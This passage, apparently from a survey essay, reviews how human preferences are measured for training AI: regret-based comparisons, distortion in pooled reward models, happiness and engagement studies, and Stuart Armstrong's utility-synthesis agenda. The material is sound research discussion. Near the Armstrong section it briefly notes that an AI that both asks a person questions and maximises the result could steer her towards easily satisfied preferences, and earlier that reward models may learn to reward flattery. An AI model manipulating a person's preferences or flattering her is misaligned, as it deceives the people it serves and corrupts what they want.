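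Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who had first learned the payoffs of a similar game. The average loss was 0.62 for the reward-sum model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that the reward-sum model typically gave a probability of 54 percent to the choice the person made, and the regret model gave 57 percent. The regret model is better, but neither predicts people's choices very well. People also tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed even when the difference in reward collected stayed the same, which is more direct evidence for the regret model.

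Using the wrong model of people's preferences can make the estimated reward wrong. If people prefer the van that heads for its destination and we assume they are adding up rewards, we will conclude that they value the moves themselves. In Knox and colleagues' experiment, the regret model produced nearly optimal driving more often than the model that adds up rewards when there were few comparisons, but both did so with enough comparisons.

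The reward-sum model also has a problem that more data can't fix. Suppose we add $2 to the reward for every move, so that a move earns $1 instead of costing $1. Two three-move clips would each gain $6, so neither the gap between them nor the predicted choices would change. But the van would now maximize its reward by driving around forever instead of making its delivery. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every episode the same length, though they gave a different reason.

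Another problem arises when outcomes depend on chance and people never make mistakes in their comparisons. Suppose a safe action pays nothing, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose $10. People who compare outcomes will prefer winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, whether the prize is $9 or $11. Their comparisons are therefore the same in both cases, even though the risk is worth taking only for $11. Ordinal utilities have the same limitation. Comparing clips by regret avoids it, because people then judge the decision to take the risk.

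But judging by regret requires knowing what the best course of action would have been. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best course hard to see in their game, and the regret model still predicted choices better. It is less plausible that raters who can't program judge by regret when they compare two attempts at a long programming task. When raters compare complete answers to the same question, no further steps follow the answers, so the two models make the same predictions. The choice between the models will matter more if developers start asking people to compare parts of long tasks.

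### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Bleichrodt and colleagues corrected people's answers to medical questions after the interview. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the answers beforehand, so that they would fit whichever model the algorithm assumes. They used the delivery game and three interventions:

- They displayed the reward collected or the regret next to each clip, without telling people to use it. This is impossible in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that we are trying to learn.
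- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with practice questions and feedback.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then after the intervention.

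| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with reward sum | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Teaching people about regret had no effect in the different game, possibly because they were tired. They reported more difficulty concentrating than the people who had learned the simpler rule. The question about decision-making didn't help either. In another version of the game, where tunnels led to random places, the new questions had no significant effect on agreement with the rules they were meant to encourage.

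Some of these groups are very small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded 19 of 49 people from the first teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The significance tests treat each choice as independent, though one person's fifty choices are probably correlated. I trust the smaller effect of the question less than the large effects of teaching and displaying numbers.

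In most cases, the interventions also led to better estimates of the reward. Making people fit a model doesn't help much, though, if the reward can't be identified from choices that fit it. For example, people taught to add up rewards followed the rule, but the reward function learned from their choices often led to poor driving, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the problem with adding a constant to every move's reward.

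One objection is that this trains people to suit the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. This reply has some merit. No wording is neutral, so researchers may as well choose it carefully. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and if one rater looks at the coins while another looks at the route, a more exact question makes their answers easier to interpret.

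But the participants' own opinions support the objection in one case. Participants rated their agreement with the rule they had learned, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". People who had learned to choose by regret gave an average rating of 6.3. Those who had learned to choose by reward collected gave an average of only 4.2, yet 75 percent of their choices followed the rule, so they were often reporting a judgement that they didn't share.

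In the game, this does limited harm, because the experimenters assigned the payoffs and could check the estimates against them. Someone rating real answers brings their own values, which nobody can check the estimates against. If training changes those values as well as how the rater expresses them, the reward model will learn the changed values. A reasonable precaution is to ask raters whether they agree with the rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, and to drop it if they don't. It seems better here to change the model than the people, since the untrained groups were already closer to regret. However, regret is harder to compute, because the algorithm has to work out the best course under each reward function it considers.

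### How comparisons hide a minority's needs

So far we've treated the raters as if they shared one reward function. Gölz and colleagues ask what happens when they don't. In their model, every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible answer and chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. A training method's distortion is

the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve ÷ the average utility of the policy the method produces,

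in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy for people on average. Gölz and colleagues assume unlimited data, so any distortion comes from what the comparisons leave out.

Suppose a language model can present some information in a table or in plain paragraphs. Out of 100 users, 19 rely on screen readers that can't handle the table, so paragraphs are worth 1 to them and the table is worth 0. The other 81 slightly prefer the table, which is worth 0.1 to them, while paragraphs are worth 0. If β is 5, the screen-reader users choose paragraphs 99 percent of the time, and the others choose the table 62 percent of the time. Overall, the table wins

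0.19 × 0.007 + 0.81 × 0.622 ≈ 0.505,

or 50.5 percent of comparisons. The reward model therefore gives the table a slightly higher score, and with enough training the language model will always use it. Its average utility is 0.081, compared with 0.19 for paragraphs.

As with the pooled kidney weights, a population in which everyone has the same very slight preference would produce the same result, and for that population the table would be the right choice. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can distinguish the two populations, however many people take part. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so if one person cares ten times as much as another, their choice probability is less than ten times as far from 50%.

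The main results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer:

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or be unlimited |

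These approximations are for large β. Distortion gets worse as people choose more reliably, because the frequency of their mistakes reveals how much they care. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, comparisons show only how many people prefer each answer.

Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other allowed policy, without giving answers scores. This helps when a single scale of scores would misrepresent the comparisons, but it wouldn't help the screen-reader users, since the table still wins a narrow majority.

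The exponential result comes from such a case. Suppose β is 10 and a model can write an expert answer, a short summary or a poem. Almost everyone values these at 1, 0.1 and 0, but one person in 5,000 values only the poem, at 1. Raters nearly always compare the summary or the poem with an expert answer. The summary wins about 223 of every million such comparisons, and the poem wins about 245 because of the few people who value only the poem. The reward model therefore scores the poem higher than the summary, although people would choose the summary 73 percent of the time if they compared the two.

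This wouldn't matter if the language model could learn to write expert answers. But if the original model almost never writes them and the trained model has to stay close to it, training can only make summaries or poems more common, and it makes poems more common. The poems have an average utility of 0.0002, and the summaries have an average utility of 0.1, which is 500 times as high. Nash learning would avoid this because the poem loses to the summary when the two are compared.

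I chose the numbers in both examples, basing them on constructions in Gölz and colleagues' proofs. The examples show what can go wrong rather than what usually happens. The poem example depends on raters seeing a very different mix of answers from the one the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two mixes match.

The ratio also depends on where we put zero. If we add 0.8 to both utilities for the 81 people who slightly prefer tables, all the choices stay the same, and so does the average loss of about 0.11 from using the table. But the averages are now 0.84 and 0.73, so the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.15. Choices alone also can't justify saying that screen-reader users care ten times as much as other people, because that means comparing utilities between people. The comparison is easy to accept in this example, because screen-reader users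 can't read the table, while the other people find an answer without one only slightly less convenient.

### A reward model for each person

Gölz and colleagues say that a pooled reward model describes a "mythical user". In the table example, this user is almost indifferent between the two formats but slightly prefers the table. None of the 100 people has that preference. Nineteen strongly prefer paragraphs, and the other 81 mildly prefer the table, though still more than twenty times as strongly as the mythical user does. The pooled scores therefore don't approximate anyone's utility function, and collecting more comparisons would only estimate the mythical user more precisely.

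Fitting a separate reward model to each person solves this. If a screen-reader user compares the formats many times, her choices will show a utility gap of about 1, and another user's will show a gap of about 0.1. The language model can then give each user the format they prefer. The average utility rises to 0.27, higher than with any single format, and nobody has to decide whose preference counts for more.

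This takes a lot of data. If someone chooses the table in 62 out of 100 comparisons, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the utility gap could be between 0.02 and 0.18. Since nobody will compare the same two formats a hundred times, a more practical approach is to use everyone's comparisons to learn which features of an answer matter, such as errors and length, and then estimate only a few weights for each person. This works as long as people differ mainly in how much they care about those features. The shared part of the model may leave out a feature that matters only to a small group.

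A personal reward model at least estimates one person's utility function, but it still assumes her errors are random. If she keeps choosing answers that flatter her, the model will give flattery a high weight, even if she would rather hear the truth.

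## Introspective reports compared with choices

We could ask a rater who keeps choosing flattering answers whether she wants flattery. If she says no and is right about herself, we learn something that more comparisons of the same kind couldn't tell us. But her reply is hard to check, because we would normally check it against her choices, and it conflicts with them.

### Happiness and choice

Economists often use happiness surveys to measure utility when they have no suitable choices to study, for example to estimate how much it bothers people when their neighbours earn more. They assume that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this assumption by describing decisions to people and asking which option they thought would make them happier and which they would choose.

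The 2,699 participants were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults from a representative telephone survey of Americans, and 633 students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 but allows only 6. On average, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time, but this varied a lot between decisions:

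| Decision | Participants | Same option for both | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Telephone survey | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | Students | 83% | 12% | 5% |
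| An interesting or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | Students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

(The students' figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way.)

The researchers included the fruit decision as a check on their method, since little besides enjoyment is at stake. For most of the other decisions, the disagreements were mainly in one direction, which random error alone would not produce. In all seven decisions where one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. Most students said they would "definitely" or "probably" choose their option, so few were nearly indifferent between the two.

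Some psychologists interpret such disagreements as mistakes, in which people know what would make them happy but fail to choose it. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* describes the opposite suspicion behind this research, that scientists may be misinterpreting what people want. The students mostly shared this suspicion. Only 7 percent said that any disagreements between their answers were mistakes, although 23 percent thought they would regret them.

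Benjamin and colleagues also asked many participants which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28 percent of cases, their answer differed from the option they said they would choose, so weak self-control may well explain some of the disagreements. But when the researchers left these cases out, people's choices still depended on more than their own happiness.

All of these answers are self-reports about hypothetical choices. The study therefore shows that people distinguish what they would choose from what would make them happy, but not how well either answer matches what they do. Real choices would have been better evidence of behaviour, but they would have introduced a second difference between the two questions, because only the question about choice would have had consequences.

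### Weights for happiness and other aims

To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, social life and physical comfort. They then estimated how strongly each aspect predicted the students' choices when the others stayed the same. Across ten decisions, own happiness had the largest weight, at 0.46, meaning that one more point for an option on the seven-point happiness scale was associated with 0.46 more points for it on the six-point choice scale. A sense of purpose came next at 0.12, followed by control over one's life and family happiness at 0.08 each, and social status at 0.06.

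The weights were closer together for the choice of career, with 0.27 for own happiness, 0.21 for family happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.16 for status. Suppose a student rates the interesting career two points above "no difference" for her own happiness, and the practical career two points above it for her family's happiness and for status. Her own happiness contributes 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 towards the interesting career. Family happiness and status contribute 2 × 0.21 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.74 towards the practical one. The model therefore leans towards the practical career, though she expects to be happier in the interesting one.

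The other aspects improve the predictions more for some decisions than for others. Across all ten decisions, ratings of one's own happiness explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 percent. For careers, adding them raised it from 24 to 37 percent. An estimate based on happiness alone would therefore predict choices well for snacks and less well for the decisions that people consider important.

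The exact weights are less reliable than their order. Aspects near the top of the list got larger weights than the same aspects further down. If something the researchers didn't ask about increases happiness and also makes an option more attractive for other reasons, the estimated weight on happiness will be too high because it includes that extra effect. Careless answers make the estimates too low. The researchers surveyed 230 students twice to measure how much their answers varied, and correcting for this variation raised the weight on own happiness from 0.46 to 0.59.

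Members of the same group later estimated weights for many more aspects of well-being by asking people directly about trade-offs between them. As with minutes and left turns in the driving example, if a woman is indifferent between one more point of control over her life and two more points of comfort, control has twice the weight of comfort for her. Researchers can choose which aspects to compare, instead of relying on jobs and colleges that happen to differ in the right ways. But the woman may never have faced a choice between control and comfort as such, so we have less reason to think she had an answer before she was asked.

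The weights may also depend on when we ask. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones. If people come to value what they have, a woman's weights could change when she falls ill, and an earlier estimate would be out of date. The pattern could also arise because people who care most about health look after it. Asking the same people again after their health changes would help distinguish these explanations.

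### Tweets that people engage with and tweets that they want

Social media companies have far more data on behaviour than any survey collects. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. This treats engagement as revealed preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the resulting rankings with what users said they wanted.

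In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets of tweets helps to separate the algorithm's effect from the users' decisions about whom to follow.

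The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
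| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement provides some information about what people say they want. But among political tweets, the algorithm favored ones that users said they wanted less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that its users were getting what they wanted.

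Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and its tweets made readers happier.

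However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people with a more one-sided view of politics. The estimate of what they want may still be right, since some people do want to read attacks on their opponents, and part of the harm falls on everyone else.

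A small change to the ranking reduced this problem. When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. Users then saw much less hostility towards the other side without seeing more tweets from their own. The change didn't override anyone's stated preferences because it only broke ties, as the public's weights did in the kidney exchange.

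These results come from a pool of about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. People might welcome polite tweets from political opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also has some influence on the chronological timeline, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

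### Impulsive and reflective preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still fail to do so. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a user has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. After each post, system 1 makes her continue automatically with probability p. Otherwise, system 2 decides, and she stops once she has had enough. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account how long system 1 is likely to keep her there.

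Suppose each post she wants is worth 6 to her, unwanted posts are worth nothing, and she could do something worth 1 in the time that any post takes. On one platform, she wants all of the ten posts she reads on an average visit, and gains 5 from each, or 50 in total. On another, she has had enough after two posts, but p is 8/9, so she reads on average p/(1 − p) = 8 more on impulse. She gains 10 from the first two and loses 8 on the rest, which leaves 2. Both platforms record ten posts per visit. If the second platform makes its posts more tempting and p rises to 11/12, the average visit grows to thirteen posts and her total falls to −1. She foresees this and stops visiting altogether. (The numbers are illustrative, but Kleinberg and colleagues built the model partly to explain users who quit abruptly after engagement has risen steadily.)

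Visit length can't distinguish the two platforms, but the decision to visit can help, because in the model system 2 makes that decision. A user who reads for hours when she visits but tries to stay away is probably on the second platform. Beth gave similar evidence by detouring around the donut store. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation system that already uses people's return visits to estimate their reflective preferences. Engagement is a better guide for some content than for others. Refilling a bowl of salad is usually fine, and a platform that makes its posts more valuable to system 2 can increase both engagement and utility.

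The weak point is the assumption that people never open the app on impulse. Under that assumption, someone who checks Twitter fifty times a day out of habit would appear to value it highly on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues also define a person's actual preferences as those of system 2, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. That definition is more plausible for crisps than for Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

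Reflective preferences are not always more generous than automatic ones. According to Milli and colleagues, researchers who studied Facebook found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. On Twitter, the pattern was the opposite for political groups. People may be embarrassed by an automatic preference for their own race but willing, on reflection, to prefer their own party.

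### Predicting choices from brain activity

Brain measurements might provide a check that depends on neither what people do nor what they say. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* explains that, with behavioural data alone, we can infer the values that guide choices only from the choices themselves. It proposes that if the activity of certain neurons reliably tracks these inferred values, we can use that activity as a separate measure of value.

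Researchers usually record brain activity while people are deciding. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, participants looked at crowdfunding projects and then chose whether to fund them. Activity in two regions associated with reward and valuation, the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, predicted their choices. But a participant who knows that a choice is coming may already be making it, so the scan may just be detecting the decision a few seconds early.

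Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tried to predict people's choices from brain activity recorded when they weren't choosing. They fitted a model relating this activity to choices, tested it on choices they hadn't used to fit it, and concluded that such predictions are feasible. The method would be useful for options that we can't offer people, or where the available choices are too limited for the usual methods.

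Still, asking people is cheaper than scanning their brains, so a scan has to tell us more than we could learn by asking. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* compared the two methods in a speed-dating experiment. People's reported impressions of faces predicted whom they later chose, but activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum did not, either alone or in combination with the reports. This is only one experiment, and it covered only a few brain regions.

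A model fitted to choices also learns to predict the mistakes in them, which for the man with the video game may include staying up late. We would learn more by fitting the model to choices we have less reason to doubt, such as plans he makes in the afternoon, and then scanning him at midnight. If his brain still responds more strongly to sleep than to the game while he reaches for the controller, that would be evidence that he is acting against his preferences. This inference assumes that the signal means the same thing at both times.

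### False answers, invented reasons and new preferences

People may lie about what they want, usually to make a better impression. None of these surveys could rule that out, but some of the answers were unflattering. Many students admitted they would take the money over the option that would make them happier, and Twitter users did not reject attacks on their political opponents. We would expect the opposite from participants who were mainly trying to look good. This is weak evidence of honesty, because students and political partisans may see nothing wrong with those answers.

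Someone can also be honest and still invent a reason. A student who has said she would choose the practical career may look for a justification and decide that it offers more purpose. This would give purpose a positive weight even if purpose didn't influence her choice. This is quite possible in the version of the survey that 201 of the students took, because the questions about other aspects came after the choices. Surveying people twice doesn't solve the problem, because they may invent the same reason both times. A better test would be to have some students choose and others rate the options for purpose, then check whether the options that the second group rated higher were more popular with the first.

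Benjamin and colleagues compared answers about choice and happiness, both from the same people and from separate groups. When the same people answered both questions, the share favouring an option differed by an average of 10.8 percentage points between choice and happiness. When separate groups answered them, the difference was 7.4 points. Asking the same people both questions therefore seems to have created part of the disagreement, perhaps because people assume that two questions call for different answers, but most of it remained with separate groups. This matters for Armstrong's proposal for constructing a person's utility function, which relies on answers to short hypothetical questions.

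Milli and colleagues reduced the risk by asking people about particular tweets they had just read. Someone who has never thought about how much political anger she wants in her timeline can still say whether she wants more tweets like this one. But judging twenty tweets in a row is different from scrolling past them, and people may get tired. The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks and found similar effects when they counted only the first five tweets in each timeline.

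### Interviews by language models

Survey respondents all get the same questions, but an interviewer can follow up on an answer that seems odd. Language models make it cheap to interview many people this way. A model could ask the rater why she chose a flattering answer, show her a less flattering one, and write a summary of her preferences for her to correct. It could also easily attribute preferences to her that she doesn't hold. One precaution is to interview similar people with questions slanted in opposite directions and see how much their summaries differ.

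We can measure whether the interview helped by holding back some of her choices and predicting them twice, first from her other choices alone and then with the summary added. Any improvement shows what her introspection contributed. We shouldn't expect perfect predictions, because people don't always give the same answer twice, as the repeated kidney surveys showed. If a person's answer to a repeated question changes 15 percent of the time, and each answer has the same independent chance of departing from her settled view, that chance is about 8 percent. Even a model that matched her settled view exactly would predict only about 92 percent of her answers correctly.

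This test has a serious flaw in the case that interests us most. If the rater sincerely says she wants the truth but keeps choosing flattery, an accurate interview will make the predictions worse. A fairer test would give her two assistants for a month each, one trained on her choices and one on her interview, and then ask which she wants to keep. She might still keep the flatterer, but she would be judging it on a month of use rather than on single answers.

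## Stuart Armstrong's proposal for constructing one person's utility function

The rater's choices, her interview answers and her verdict after two months of use may conflict, and none of the methods so far gives a general rule for combining them. In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for finding such a rule. He starts with one person at one time, breaks the person's preferences into small pieces, and assembles the pieces into a utility function he calls U_H. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that safe AI was possible this way, and a 95 percent chance that some of the ideas would be very useful for other alignment methods.

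### Partial preferences

Armstrong calls the pieces partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in a person's mental model that differ in only one respect. "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" is an example. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes someone going to the cinema who would like to take a friend. This person's mental model contains the film, themselves, and the friend's presence or absence, and leaves out nearly everything else.

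Armstrong gives a more formal version in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A mental model has variables, and a state S fixes some of them and leaves the rest open. The person's judgement J compares two states, with

J(S, S′) = −J(S′, S).

If J(S, S′) is positive, the person prefers S to S′, and the size of J(S, S′) is the weight of that preference. J is undefined for most pairs of states because the person has never compared them. A reader objected that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that J(S, S′) = −J(S′, S). Armstrong replied that this is a conditional preference. The model then needs another variable, such as what the person ate yesterday.

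Armstrong admits that the weight is hard to define. He uses it to mean both how much better one situation is than another and how much the person cares about getting the better one. He thinks these usually go together in people.

Armstrong places preferences inside mental models, so the theorem he proved with Mindermann, which covers only behaviour, does not apply. The chess player who overlooked the knight and the one who wanted to lose make the same moves, but they picture the game differently. Armstrong acknowledges that placing preferences there is a normative assumption, and someone who thinks preferences are whatever explains a person's actions will disagree with it.

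### Connecting mental symbols to the world

To use "I wish I was rich", we have to find out what in the brain stands for "I" and "rich". Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes testing guesses about what brain activity means by checking what they predict. If we think a certain pattern of firing neurons means "rabbit", we can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If a pattern we labelled "hunger" appears only when the person is having sex, the label is wrong and we should try another.

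This test can mislead us if we choose the patterns too freely. A brain has so many neurons that some complicated combination of them will track almost anything by chance. Armstrong warns against this kind of overfitting.

The test also can't separate concepts that always occur together. This hardly matters in ordinary life, where a preference for one is in practice a preference for the other, but it matters when one occurs without the other. For example, people who want "natural" food usually associate the word with being healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If a new food is healthy and non-polluting but comes from a laboratory, Armstrong would use those associations to work out what the person cares about.

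### Short questions

A person makes very few comparisons at any moment, so we have to prompt the rest. Armstrong does this with one-step hypotheticals, which are brief questions about situations the person isn't in, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He keeps them brief because a long conversation gives the questioner more power to change the person's values. For the same reason, each question should be the first the person gets in some period, such as a week.

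Nobody could ask one person millions of questions under these conditions, so the AI would have to estimate how the person would have answered each one if it had been asked first. Armstrong also wants to ensure that the AI gains nothing from particular answers, because a system that both asks the questions and maximises the resulting utility function has a reason to steer the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

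A reader asked whether such questions reveal preferences or force people to make them up. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expects the answers to be less consistent than answers to everyday questions, but not random. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues supports both expectations, since asking the same people about happiness and choice seems to have caused only part of the disagreement between their answers. Keeping the questions short therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

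Some brief questions start a long chain of thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example from the fire at Notre-Dame, where ten firefighters could save a relic, but with a 10 percent chance that all of them die. Answering whether they should try requires weighing the relic, the lives and the odds, so the answer combines several partial preferences. Armstrong wants to keep such composite answers separate from simple ones.

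### Adding up the pieces

The synthesis then goes like this:

1. Group similar partial preferences, and extend each group to situations the person hasn't considered. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in every possible world. It still says nothing about music.
2. Normalise the extended preferences, which means putting them on a common scale.
3. Multiply each one by its weight and add them up.
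4. Let meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, raise or lower the weights. Then add again.

We can try this on the man with the video game. Suppose his teammates need him until midnight tonight, and short questions have produced three partial preferences. He would rather be rested than tired, rather play than not play, and rather not abandon his teammates. After extending them to all three bedtimes and putting them on a scale from 0 to 1, we get this table (all the numbers are invented):

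| Preference | Weight | Bed at eleven | Bed at midnight | Bed at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being rested | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Playing | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not abandoning teammates | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5** | **7.5** | **8** |

One o'clock is slightly ahead. But the man also wishes that games mattered less to him, and this meta-preference has a weight of 3. If we subtract it from the weight on playing, as Armstrong does in one of his own examples, that weight falls from 6 to 3. The totals become 5, 6 and 5, so midnight is now best.

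The result depends heavily on how strong we think the wish is. If its weight is below 1, one o'clock is still the best bedtime, and if it is above 5, eleven is best. Armstrong hopes that such details won't matter much, meaning that every reasonable version of the procedure should avoid disasters. None of these bedtimes is a disaster, but working out when the man should go to bed requires a good measurement of the meta-preference, and Armstrong doesn't say how to get one.

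Meta-preferences could also be circular. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong prevents this by putting meta-preferences in an order and letting each one affect only those below it. Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis, such as a philosopher's wish that considered principles count for more. *Toy model #6* also puts using reasoning to settle conflicts in this category, because people don't always give up a view when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, and we wouldn't always want them to.

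Armstrong treats preferences about what kind of person to be more carefully, because he thinks they are more fragile. Suppose a woman wants to be honest and kind. One future scores 9 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another scores 4 for each. The first future has the higher total, 9 to 8. Armstrong would by default use something close to each future's lower score, which favours the second future, 4 to 0, so that she doesn't lose one part of her character to gain more of another.

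### A correction to the method

Three months later, in *Toy model piece #5: combining partial preferences*, Armstrong wrote that his way of adding preferences "fails" when the preferences cover different sets of options. In a version of his example that uses cities instead of letters, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam, and prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Berlin and Lisbon. All five preferences have a weight of 1. The old method gives a city half a point for each comparison it wins and subtracts half a point for each one it loses. Cardiff wins two and scores 1. Bangkok wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1. If she also prefers Bangkok to Rome, Bangkok moves ahead of Cardiff, even though she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok.

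In the new method, each partial preference asks for a gap between two utilities equal to its weight. We choose the utility function that comes closest to all the requested gaps by minimising

Σ wᵢ·(wᵢ − (U(better) − U(worse)))².

Berlin, Lisbon and Rome each appear in only one comparison, so they can be exactly 1 below Bangkok without affecting anything else. For the other three cities, let x be the gap from Cardiff to Bangkok, which by symmetry is also the gap from Bangkok to Amsterdam. We minimise 2(1 − x)² + (1 − 2x)², which gives x = 2/3. Cardiff is then 4/3 above Amsterdam, a compromise between the gap of 2 implied by the two steps through Bangkok and the gap of 1 she reports when she compares the cities directly.

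The formula also handles circular preferences, which Armstrong allows for in *Toy model piece #1: partial preferences revisited*. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly, the best fit gives all three the same utility. Both methods give the same result for the man's bedtime, because his three preferences concern different things and don't require conflicting utility gaps.

*Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the corrected procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a red cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with a weight of 12 each. If the floor counts as 0, the first preference would put the right bin at 10 points and the other two would put it at 12. The fitted value is 10.46. The robot cares less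 about the blue eggs, which get 8.60. It also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating the two kinds of object alike. This is too weak to make the values equal but brings them closer, to about 9.8 and 9.2.

Armstrong's method gives an odd result for the conveyor belt that brings the objects. The robot would rather a blue egg didn't move along the belt and out of the room, but it has no preference between the belt and anywhere else. Because no preference connects the two, Armstrong sets the average utility of each to zero, which gives a blue egg at the start of the belt a utility of +2 for no good reason. He removes this by adding a second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter. He could do so because he was free to choose the robot's meta-preferences. A real person may have the same gap in their preferences and no meta-preference that covers it.

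### Why a utility function, and why a constructed one

Armstrong wants to construct a utility function for a person, though he doesn't claim that people have one. One reason is that it can be applied in new situations. The man's weights for rest, play and loyalty still apply on holiday, for example, when a record of his habits is little help in deciding when he should go to bed.

His other reason is stability. He expects people to gain more control over their own minds, and thinks that pressure to be consistent will push their preferences towards a utility function anyway. Suppose someone prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and chocolate mousse to maple pie. They might pay for each swap and end up with the mousse they started with. Armstrong points out that real people notice the cycle and stop. But then the dessert they keep depends on which one they got first,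 and he would rather resolve the conflicting preferences deliberately than leave the result to chance.

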